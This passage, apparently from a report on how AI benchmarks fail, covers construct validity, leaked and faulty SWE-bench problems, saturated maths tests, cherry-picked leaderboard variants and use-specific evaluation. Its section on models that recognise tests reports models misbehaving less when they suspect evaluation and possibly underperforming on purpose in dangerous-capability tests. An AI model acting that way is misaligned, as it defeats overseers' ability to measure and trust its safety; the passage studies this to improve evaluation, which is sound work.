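| Use statistical methods | Justify the sample size and report uncertainty | Large sample, repeated runs, standard deviations |
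| Conduct an error analysis | Find out why models fail | None |
| Justify construct validity | Defend each step from definition to claim | Compares itself with earlier mathematics sets, but says little about logical reasoning in general |

They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but that its builders should have been clearer about how this relates to "logical reasoning". They suggest that builders publish the completed checklist with each benchmark and give a reason for every item they skip. That would help readers, but a builder can complete a checklist honestly and still be wrong about what the questions measure. Checking that requires looking at the questions and at how models score on them.

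### Searching benchmarks for a particular use

Someone who wants a model to write programs in the language Go can't read tens of thousands of test questions to see how many involve Go. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that finds the relevant questions. The user describes a use in ordinary words, and a language model writes three sample questions in different formats. The tool then searches about 70,000 questions from more than 20 benchmark suites for the closest in meaning, and a language model removes the obviously irrelevant ones. A search takes about five seconds.

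To check content validity, the researchers changed one detail of a request at a time and had a language model judge whether the retrieved items were relevant. For requests to write a function, 87 per cent of the items were relevant for Python, 29 per cent for Java and 10 per cent for Go. For requests to write a story, 76 per cent were relevant for fantasy and 52 per cent for historical fiction. A high "coding" score from these suites is therefore mainly evidence of ability in Python.

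Ten practitioners made 4,260 judgments to check the tool. On new requests that practitioners had suggested, their average relevance rating was 0.70, close to the language model's 0.67. But on requests that already had a dedicated benchmark, the practitioners' average was 0.58 and the language model's was 0.88. The comparison between programming languages relies on the language model alone, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. The gap between Python and Go is very large, though, and an ordinary keyword search showed the same pattern.

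Diddee and colleagues also tested convergent validity. They ranked eight models on a dedicated benchmark and again on the items that the tool had retrieved for the same use. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Eight models make 28 pairs. If 21 pairs keep their order and seven reverse, τ is 14/28, or 0.5. Small sets of questions give unstable rankings anyway, so the researchers calculated a difference:

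Δ = τ(gold) − τ(retrieved)

The first term is the agreement between a small sample of the dedicated benchmark and the full benchmark. The second is the agreement between the retrieved items and an equally small sample of that benchmark. A Δ near zero means the retrieved items rank models about as faithfully as a small sample of the benchmark would.

Δ was near zero for some uses, but for others the model rankings partly reversed. On questions about Hinduism, models near the top of a multiple-choice benchmark could rank near the bottom on items from HellaSwag, where the model completes a passage. Diddee and colleagues attribute such reversals to different scoring rules, different interpretations of the same skill, and the difference between recalling a fact and applying it. For example, "solving puzzles" meant counting coloured objects in one benchmark and helping someone with a crossword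 in another.

These reversals are weaker evidence against the benchmarks than they appear. One HellaSwag item was about how to learn about ancient Hinduism, and a model might complete it well while knowing little about Hindu gods. The researchers kept any use whose retrieved items people rated at least partially relevant on average, so some of the disagreement probably comes from items that were only loosely related to the use.

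### Whether tests with the same name agree

Desai and colleagues avoided the search problem by comparing whole benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and dropped eight that gave unreliable rankings.

Reasoning benchmarks mostly ranked models similarly. But their rankings matched those from knowledge benchmarks about as well, so the scores gave little basis for distinguishing a model's reasoning ability from its knowledge.

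Safety benchmarks often disagreed even when they were meant to measure the same concept, and many correlations within the groups for bias, refusal and detecting unsafe content were close to zero or negative. A developer could truthfully report a good result for "bias" on one benchmark while another ranked the same model near the bottom. Benchmarks of refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) gave strongly opposite rankings, as their builders intended. A model that refuses everything would get full marks for refusal and none for over-refusal, so a model called "safe" because of its refusal score alone may only be unhelpful.

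Two benchmarks with the same scoring format, such as multiple choice, tended to agree more than two meant to measure the same concept. In an analysis that included both factors, the coefficient was 0.275 for shared format and 0.138 for shared concept.

Low agreement doesn't prove that the safety benchmarks are bad, because bias may consist of several unrelated problems that need separate tests. High agreement among capability benchmarks is also ambiguous, because some models may be better at almost everything. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of this general ability.

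### Separating ability from model size

In a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns tried to control for model size, one obvious source of general ability. He used results for 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of puzzle from BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between two kinds of puzzle was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the part of each result predicted by model size.

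Psychologists usually analyse such data with a latent factor model:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's scores, f is its underlying abilities, and L records how strongly each score depends on each ability. The term e is error specific to one test, caused for example by a confusing instruction. When Kearns fitted this equation to the raw scores, a single factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the puzzles shared. An earlier study had called a similar factor "Artificial General Ability". Kearns considers the factor mostly a stand-in for model size, because it rose with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

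He let size influence each ability directly and assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve, since they level off near chance at the bottom and 100 per cent at the top. With these changes, the three main factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. The first was strongest in simple counting and parsing, the second in sarcasm and judgments about causes, and the third in keeping track of several steps.

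The S-shaped curve seems to account for most of this split. A version with the curve but without size produced almost the same one, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent. In the full version, all three factors still rose with size. Adding size improved the balance between fit and simplicity, but the thesis does not show that these abilities are separate from size.

Kearns then held out each kind of puzzle in turn, fitted the method to the lowest 80 per cent of its scores, and predicted the highest 20 per cent. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method that makes no allowance for measurement error, and 3.56 for size alone. His method beat the rival on 12 of the 19 kinds, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70 per cent of it came from one kind, "Temporal Sequences". Combining many tests clearly predicted an unfamiliar puzzle better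 than size did, but it is still unclear which way of combining them is best. Every test here was a multiple-choice puzzle, so the result may not extend to longer or more practical work.

### When an imperfect benchmark still ranks models well

A buyer choosing between models may not need a benchmark that measures exactly what its name says. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that benchmarks have to serve as proxies because nobody can test a system on every possible input. ImageNet was valuable, in his view, because success on its categories suggested success on other images. Kearns's correlations give this some support and partly answer Raji and colleagues, since results on one narrow set of puzzles carried information about results on others. The correlations between kinds of puzzle varied widely, however, from 0.11 to 0.93.

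Nguyen sets two conditions. The models must not have trained on the benchmark, and they must have learned the intended concept instead of a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them. A simple equation shows why failures of this kind matter more for rankings than a benchmark that is merely too hard:

score = a + b × quality + d

Quality is how good a model is at the real job. The numbers a and b are the same for every model, with b above zero, and d is a distortion that differs from model to model. If model 1 is really better than model 2, the benchmark puts them in the right order when

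b × (quality₁ − quality₂) > d₂ − d₁

Unusually hard questions that lower every model's score by 20 points don't change the ranking. But if only one model gains 5 points from familiarity with the question format, it will outscore any better model whose true lead is worth less than 5 points on the benchmark. Large leads are therefore more reliable than small ones.

Preparing models equally before testing can reduce these distortions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that models ranked differently on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings became much more alike after the researchers adapted every model to the type of task.

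Rankings can also carry over from artificial data to real data. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic bibliographic data, compared its ranking of 24 text-embedding models with their rankings on two real collections. These models turn text into numbers for uses such as search. The researchers set a minimum correlation of 0.6 before running most of the tests, and all eight comparisons met it, even when three less capable models were excluded.

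A ranking that holds on one dataset may not hold on the next. *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026) ranked image models on pictures of the gut taken by swallowed cameras. The order on the original dataset closely matched the order on one outside dataset but only weakly matched the order on another. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that models typically moved six or seven places between commonsense benchmarks and other tasks. A ranking is most useful when the leads are large, the models are equally prepared, and someone has checked the order on work close to the buyer's own. That check should cover more than the top few models, because in the camera study the model that came second on one of the outside datasets had ranked eighth on the original.

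## Leaked questions, faulty answer keys and saturated tests

A benchmark can rank models well at release and badly two years later, even if its questions stay the same. By then, models may have trained on the answers, or they may all score near the top. Developers may also have learned to pick and tune models for the test. Some models behave differently when they detect a test. Mistakes in the answer key hardly matter while models fail most of the questions, but they can decide the ranking once the best models get nearly everything else right.

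### The history of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a programming benchmark released in 2023, takes its problems from real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives an "issue", a description of a fault, together with the project's code from before the repair, and has to change the code to fix the fault. The tests come from the original programmer's repair, and the model never sees them. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Others passed before and should still pass, to check that the model has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

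Many of the original problems were unfair, because the issue was too vague or the tests rejected correct repairs. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon quoted scores on it as a matter of course when they launched models. An early estimate, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still cites, was that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems remained faulty. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself.)

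By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to the models' limits or to faults in the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that followed. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the problems, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One set of tests required a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for work that the description didn't include. For example, one original repair had fixed three faults in a mathematics library,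 but the model received a description of only one.

That makes 82 faulty problems, about 16 per cent of the benchmark. If the other 418 are sound, a model with no inside knowledge of the test would probably score at most about 84 per cent. The slow progress towards 81 per cent may therefore have been due more to the test's ceiling than to the models' abilities.

Some models had test questions or answers in their training data, a problem called contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a new setting called edit_only, which the issue did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the web software in question, had added this setting around version 4.1. Contamination is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because its projects are public and AI developers train models on public code.

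OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models from different companies over 15 turns per problem. GPT-5.2 reproduced a repair, including its exact condition, from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code verbatim. Gemini 3 Flash supplied details of a problem's description and repair from its identification number alone.

A simple equation shows what leaks do to a score:

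score = a + c(m − a)

Here, a is the model's accuracy on questions it has not seen, c is the share of questions that leaked, and m is its accuracy on the leaked questions. If a fifth of the questions leaked, a model that gets 60 per cent of unseen questions and 95 per cent of leaked ones right scores 67 per cent. Leaks raise some models' scores more than others', so they can reverse a ranking. OpenAI published examples of leaks but no estimate of c or m, so nobody knows how many points the leaks added.

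The faulty tests lowered scores and the leaks raised them, but the two errors do not cancel out, because the faulty problems reward memorization. On a problem with a hidden requirement, a model that has memorized the original repair passes, while a model that produces a different but valid repair fails. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

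OpenAI instead recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and seemed less affected by leaks. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI carried out another audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and researchers found 200 broken tasks, while a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it. The withdrawal date comes from *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax.

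A model that passes 80.3 per cent of 731 tasks fails 144. At least 200 of the tasks are broken, so it must have passed at least 56 of those. Some had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. The score could therefore be too high or too low. Even when a pass is valid, a project might not accept the code, as METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) points out.

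### How common faulty scoring is

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for faults. The model read each task's instructions, its scoring rule and any software it depended on, and flagged major faults in 25.7 per cent of the tasks. The figure was 13.2 per cent for mathematics, where a question usually has one numerical answer, and 42.2 per cent for safety, where scoring often relies on a language model or a list of criteria. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9 per cent and changed the models' ranking.

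The auditor also makes mistakes. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands, an older version of Claude found 14 of the 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had identified independently. Only 58 per cent of its findings matched their list, although some of the others were also real faults. On two science benchmarks, 50 and 41 per cent of the findings matched lists compiled by other researchers. But even if half of the flagged tasks were sound, about one task in eight would still have a major fault. The result for safety benchmarks is especially worrying, because buyers have few other ways to compare models on safety.

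Statistics can reduce the number of questions that people need to check. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a method that flags questions that unusually many models get wrong. A language model then explains what may be wrong with the question, and a person decides whether it is faulty. Across nine benchmarks, 84 per cent of the flagged questions were faulty. One benchmark listed "$5" as the answer and marked "5 dollars" wrong. In one comparison, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after the researchers revised the benchmark. Because the method starts from surprising failures, it is likely to miss tests that accept wrong answers.

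Careful review before publication takes a lot of time and still misses faults. The builders of Terminal-Bench 2 spent an average of three hours of human review on each task and also had an AI agent try to cheat. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor asked Claude to rate how well the tests covered each task, and Claude gave 15 tasks a low rating. Somebody therefore has to keep checking benchmarks after publication, but the Stanford researchers found that builders were often reluctant to commit to this. Epoch AI has started to do some of this checking for other people's benchmarks through its Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October. After each correction, readers can no longer compare new scores directly with old ones.

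### When every model scores near the top

Epoch AI built FrontierMath in 2024 because the best models had begun to score alike on older mathematics benchmarks. It added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, in July 2025. Mathematicians, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each spent weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question with an answer that a program could check. The page of sample problems suggested that AI might not solve some of them for decades, but AI solved all of them within 14 months.

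| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | Original | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revised in June 2026 | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Revised in June 2026 | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Revised in June 2026 | 97.6% |

The two middle scores on the original version come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The other figures, and the account of how the problems came about, come from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

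Part of the jump from 38 to 83 per cent came from the revision. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven. If the expected answer was unreachable on all 19, the maximum score on the original was 62 per cent. Even on that assumption, the models improved substantially. GPT-5.4 Pro solved about six in ten of the solvable problems, and GPT-6 Astra now solves nearly all of them.

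Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated after Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved. Astra still does not solve every problem in every run. Its score of 97.6 per cent corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. Claude Fable 5's score corresponds to 37, and a gap of three problems could easily be due to luck.

Saturation hides differences between models. In the equation NIST uses to estimate ability and difficulty together, the scores of two models with abilities of 0 and 2 would differ by about 16 problems on a test of 41 problems of average difficulty. The same gap in ability, between models at 4 and 6, would change the score by less than one problem.

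A saturated test still has uses. A developer who makes a cheaper version of a model can check that it has kept the ability the test measures, and a buyer can rule out weak models or compare what a correct answer costs. People can also study how a model reaches its answers. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last unsolved problem, said earlier models looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

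The usual remedy for saturation is a harder test, but that can be too hard to separate the models. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved by August 2026. To score, a model must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Of the first five models tested, Astra solved two problems and the other four solved none, so the test could not rank those four. It is also expensive, with a budget of $300 per problem, or up to $20,400 per model.

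### Choosing the best score and tuning for the test

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes. A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of the time. New requests arrive every day, so developers cannot simply train on a fixed list of answers. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of two million of these contests, found that scores could also rise because some developers tested many unreleased variants of a model and published only one score. Meta had 27 variants in the Arena before it released Llama 4, while Google had ten and academic laboratories had none.

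Even if all the variants are equally good, the best score will be too high:

expected best score = true score + z × s

In this equation, s is the standard error of one variant's score, and z grows with the number of variants, from about 0.6 for two to 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. The Arena's margins of error were often about 20 points either way, which makes s about 10. A developer that entered 27 identical models could therefore expect the highest score to be about 20 points too high.

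Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena, which runs the Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores is noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes the better score benefits from that noise.

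The size of the effect is in dispute. Singh and colleagues give two different results for their simulation, about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. In LMArena's own analysis, a developer that tests 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain disappears as new users vote. LMArena also argues that choosing the best of several variants that really differ gives users a better model.

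LMArena's estimate is more convincing for a score that has been up for months, but companies quote the early score in launch announcements, before the new votes have come in. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objects that in its first public replies LMArena avoided the main complaint, that companies can hide their unsuccessful variants. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and LMArena's reputation depends on the leaderboard.

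Developers can also tune a model for the test. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in the Arena that it had customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena added the publicly available version and said Meta should have made the customisation clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Singh and colleagues found that when 70 per cent of a model's training examples came from the Arena, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed requests and a language model as judge, so the gain in the real Arena could differ.

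Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every submitted variant's score permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. This would discourage cherry-picking, but companies might then stop testing early versions in public. LMArena promised only that, if a developer tests more than ten variants in parallel, the Arena will mark the score as provisional until it has 2,000 votes from after the release. Those votes will remove most of the luck from the score, but the low-scoring variants will stay unpublished and the released model will still be tuned to the Arena.

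Developers can also choose among test set-ups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the model on a set of unfamiliar game-like environments. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects, and 99.9 per cent with software that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the higher figure. Both scores are genuine, and the higher one cost less to achieve, but a customer whose software discards the reasoning should expect performance closer to the lower one.

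### Models that recognise a test

In its reasoning on the edit_only problem, GPT-5.2 wrote that hidden tests would check the new behaviour, so it had recognised the task as a test. This does little harm in a programming benchmark, because the model has to produce working code either way. It matters more in a safety test, which is meant to show how the model behaves when it does not expect to be checked.

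In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use with accuracy well above chance, though not perfectly. Some models wrote that a scenario looked staged. In experiments, changing a model's belief about whether a situation was real sometimes changed its behaviour, and models tended to misbehave less when they believed it was a test. The size of the effect varied widely between models and scenarios.

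The consequence for a safety score is easy to calculate:

measured rate = r × b₁ + (1 − r) × b₂

Here r is the share of test cases that the model recognises, b₁ is how often it misbehaves in those, and b₂ is how often it misbehaves when it believes the situation is real. Suppose the model recognises 60 per cent of the cases, and misbehaves in 1 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. The measured misbehaviour rate will be 4.6 per cent. In ordinary use, where the model might suspect a test only 5 per cent of the time, the rate would be about 9.6 per cent.

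A good safety score is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one, especially if the scenarios look artificial. In tests of dangerous abilities, scores may be too low rather than too high, because a model may deliberately perform badly.

Evaluators can count how often a model's output mentions being tested, but the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also make scenarios more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real use. This takes more work, raises privacy problems and may have real side effects if the test has access to working software. Evaluators can also compare the results with the system's behaviour after release, although rare failures may take a long time to show up.

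### Secret questions and new questions

A model cannot have memorised a question it has never seen, so a lower score on new questions can be a sign that the old ones leaked. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of how well models attack software, but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze. The new version may also be harder, so leaks may not explain the whole difference.

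NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which began in July 2026, tries to prevent leaks by keeping the test data away from developers. NIST (2026) sets out two ways to take part. Data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can obtain and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, and NIST tests them all on the same data with the same scoring rule. NIST plans to publish each model's scores and their uncertainty, naming the model, dataset and task.

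The first three tasks all ask a model to interpret images, as NIST's *AITE Overview* explains:

- In the quantum-dot task, which has 641 trials, the images relate to the control of tiny semiconductor devices that hold single electrons. The score is the mean squared error, so large mistakes count more than small ones.
- The genomics task has 10,000 trials on variants in human DNA, and the score is the average error rate.
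- The public-safety task has 3,000 trials on recognising emergencies in imagery. It uses a detection cost function, a kind of score that weighs missed events against false alarms.

The programme is still small. It opened with these three tests and results from one example model, though NIST hopes to add hundreds of tasks. NIST posts results for every submitted system, so participants cannot hide a bad one. This addresses the main complaint about Chatbot Arena, but a company can still try many variants elsewhere and submit only the best.

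Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. They can read AITE's test plans and scoring rules but not the test data, which NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* promises to protect as controlled unclassified information. FrontierMath's problems are also almost all private. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the full set, yet the June 2026 revision dealt with errors in 42 per cent of it. According to 量子位, Epoch began its audit after OpenAI found more mistakes than expected during testing.

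OpenAI could find them because it had paid for FrontierMath and could see many of the problems. This access may have given it an advantage over its competitors. Epoch AI could check for one because it had kept 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems from OpenAI. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 per cent of those 20 and 25 per cent of the 28 that OpenAI could see, so there was no sign of an advantage on Tier 4. On the easier tiers, it did better on the problems OpenAI could see, solving 52 per cent of them and 42 per cent of those withheld. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

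Testers can instead write new questions for every round. First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, gave five AI systems ten unpublished research problems in October and allowed each system 24 hours. Thirty experts then met for two days to grade the anonymous solutions. The best system solved nine problems, while the one built on a freely downloadable model solved none. First Proof published the problems, solutions, referee reports, costs and logs, so anyone can look for mistakes in the grading.

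However, each round is small and uses different problems. The best system solved two more problems than in the previous round, but the new problems may have suited it better.

| | Fixed public questions | Sequestered questions | New questions each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | SWE-bench Verified | AITE | First Proof |
| Protection from leaks | Weak, and weaker with age | Strong while the data stay secret | Strong until publication |
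| Who can check the answers | Anyone | The data provider and NIST | Anyone, after the round |
| Comparison over time | Direct, until leaks distort it | Direct | Rough, because difficulty varies |
| Main cost | Repeated audits | Secure facilities and trusted reviewers | New problems and expert graders |

An evaluator can combine these methods, for example by keeping a core of secret questions for comparison over time and publishing some of them after retiring them. An independent reviewer could check the rest under a confidentiality agreement. Neither step would make the questions resemble a particular buyer's work. NIST warns against expecting performance on AITE's tasks to carry over to new data and tasks, and says some generalisation may be possible only once the programme has many more tasks.

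## Why a test must be tied to a use case

Even a benchmark with secret questions and a faultless answer key tests every model on one fixed mix of tasks, and few buyers have exactly that mix. One shop's refund assistant may mostly tell customers when their money will arrive, while another's mostly handles arguments about damaged furniture. The case for testing each use separately rests on four premises:

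- A model's success rate varies with the kind of input.
- Uses differ in how often each kind of input comes up.
- Mistakes differ in what they cost.
- The people and software around a model change its results.

So no single score can show whether a model is fit for every use. But if one model does better than another on every kind of input, it will make fewer mistakes on any mix of them, and a buyer can choose between the two without knowing the mix. She would still have to find out whether the better model is good enough for her purpose.

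### Evidence that results depend on the use

A language model can answer one request well and confidently give a wrong answer to another that looks similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats this unevenness as an information problem, because users see an average score but need to know how reliable the model is on their own task. Gans cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar. In a field study of customer-support staff, an AI assistant raised average productivity, but the gains differed substantially between workers and kinds of problem.

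Gans's own contribution is theoretical. He imagines a bridge of alternating 2-metre and 8-metre spans, in which a long span stands for a large gap in what a model knows. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge walks 80 per cent of the distance on long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. If spans over 6 metres are unsafe, the engineer's average wrongly suggests that the bridge is safe. An evaluator who gives every topic equal weight can make the same mistake when most users' requests are about the topics the model knows least. Conversely, a shop whose customers mostly ask easy questions may find a model more reliable than its score suggests.

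The software around a model can also greatly change its results. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends the τ-bench family of benchmarks to a bank's customer service, where an agent has to find the relevant rules among roughly 700 linked documents before it changes an account. Even leading models completed only about 25.5 per cent of the tasks on a single attempt. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which uses the same 97 tasks, reports that the best models reached about 40 per cent when the necessary documents were included in the agent's instructions. A better search tool could therefore raise a bank's results without changing the model. Newer models probably do better in both conditions, though the gap may remain.

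### Weighing frequency, error rate and cost

An evaluator can combine these considerations in one formula:

expected loss per request = Σ fᵢ × eᵢ × cᵢ

The sum runs over the kinds of input. For each kind i, fᵢ is its share of all requests, eᵢ is how often the system gets it wrong, and cᵢ is the average cost of a mistake. eᵢ has to be the error rate of the whole system as the buyer will use it, including the people and software involved. A benchmark can supply only an estimate of eᵢ. The shop has to get fᵢ from its own records and cᵢ from its accounts.

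Suppose the shop is choosing between two models for its refund assistant. Model A correctly handles 95 per cent of routine questions and 60 per cent of disputes. Model B correctly handles 88 per cent of routine questions and 80 per cent of disputes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if 90% of requests are routine | 91.5% | 87.2% |
| Accuracy if 40% of requests are routine | 74.0% | 83.2% |
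| Loss per 1,000 requests if 90% are routine, a routine mistake costs $5 and a dispute mistake costs $50 | $2,225 | $1,540 |

If r is the share of routine questions, A's lead in accuracy is 27r − 20 percentage points. The models are equally accurate when about 74 per cent of questions are routine. A shop that chose A when the share was 90 per cent would have the less accurate model if a bad batch of chairs brought the share down to 70 per cent, even though neither model had changed.

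*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proves a more general result of this kind. It compares the mix of easy and hard questions in a benchmark with the mix in the intended use. The distance between the two mixes is the average amount questions would have to move along a scale of difficulty to turn one mix into the other. This distance limits how far one model's lead over another on the benchmark can differ from its lead in use. A model whose benchmark lead exceeds that limit will also lead in use, but a smaller lead may reverse. The paper suggests giving every level of difficulty equal weight when evaluators have no particular use in mind, but a shop with records of its own requests has no reason to do that.

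The last row of the table shows the cost of mistakes. When 90 per cent of questions are routine, A is 4.3 points more accurate than B, but its mistakes cost the shop $685 more per 1,000 requests because they are concentrated in disputes. At that mix, B is cheaper whenever a mistake in a dispute costs more than about three times as much as a mistake on a routine question.

If the shop can tell disputes from routine questions as they arrive, it can send disputes to B and everything else to A, which reduces the loss to $1,225. Gans makes a similar point about his bridge, where a person who can see the spans will cross the short ones and stay off the long ones.

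These figures are only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate them. If the shop tests each model on 50 disputes, the margin of error is about 11 points either way for B and 14 for A. Fifty disputes are just about enough to show that a 20-point gap is not due to chance, but not enough for a 10-point gap.

### Screening for rare cases

Expected loss also depends on how common the thing a system looks for is. Suppose a bank buys an AI tool that flags fraudulent payments. The tool flags 90 per cent of fraudulent payments (its sensitivity) and passes 95 per cent of honest ones (its specificity).

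The bank could use it to check payments that staff already find odd, of which one in ten is fraudulent. Among 1,000 such payments, the tool flags 90 of the 100 frauds and 45 of the 900 honest payments, so 67 per cent of its alarms are right. The bank could instead run the tool on every payment, of which one in 1,000 is fraudulent. Among 100,000 payments, it then flags 90 of the 100 frauds and 4,995 honest payments, and under 2 per cent of its alarms are right. In general:

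share of alarms that are right = s × p / (s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p))

Here s is the sensitivity, t is the specificity, and p is the share of payments that are fraudulent.

Overall accuracy barely reflects this difference, at 94.5 per cent in one use and 95.0 per cent in the other. If the bank checks every payment, a tool that never raises an alarm would be 99.9 per cent accurate.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, explain why accuracy is such a poor guide here. They write the expected loss of a yes-or-no tool as:

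loss = c × (1 − p) × (false alarm rate) + (1 − c) × p × (miss rate)

The number c, between 0 and 1, is the relative weight given to a false alarm, and 1 − c is the relative weight given to a miss. When c is one half, accuracy equals 1 minus twice the loss, so ranking tools by accuracy treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. Flores and colleagues point out that in criminal sentencing, this would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They had a language model sort 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences by the measures the papers used for such tools, and accuracy was the most common measure at the two conferences that were not about health.

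The bank can use the same reasoning to decide whether to have the tool at all. Suppose a false alarm costs $5 of a clerk's time. If the tool checks only odd payments, it is worth having if a missed fraud costs the bank more than $2.50. If it checks every payment, it is worth having only if a missed fraud costs more than about $280. The tool might then be worth paying for at a bank worried about large transfers, but it would not be at a shop worried about $30 orders.

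Both calculations use the same sensitivity and specificity for the tool, but these rates might differ between the two uses, because honest payments that staff find odd probably look more like fraud than honest payments in general do. The bank would have to measure both rates on payments from its intended use.

### From a use case to test scenarios

An evaluator needs a list of the kinds of input before she can fill in the formula. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, gives a procedure for making one. The procedure begins with a worksheet of six elements. The table shows the worksheet filled in for the refund assistant.

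| Element | Refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Use case | An AI agent handles refund requests by chat and can issue payments |
| Sector | Online retail |
| Users | Direct: customers. Indirect: the clerks who take over difficult cases |
| Intended outcomes | Customers get correct refunds without waiting for a clerk |
| Expected impacts | Positive: shorter waits and lower costs. Negative: wrong payments and wrongful refusals |
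| Performance indicators and metrics | Error rate for each kind of request, money lost, share of cases passed to a clerk |

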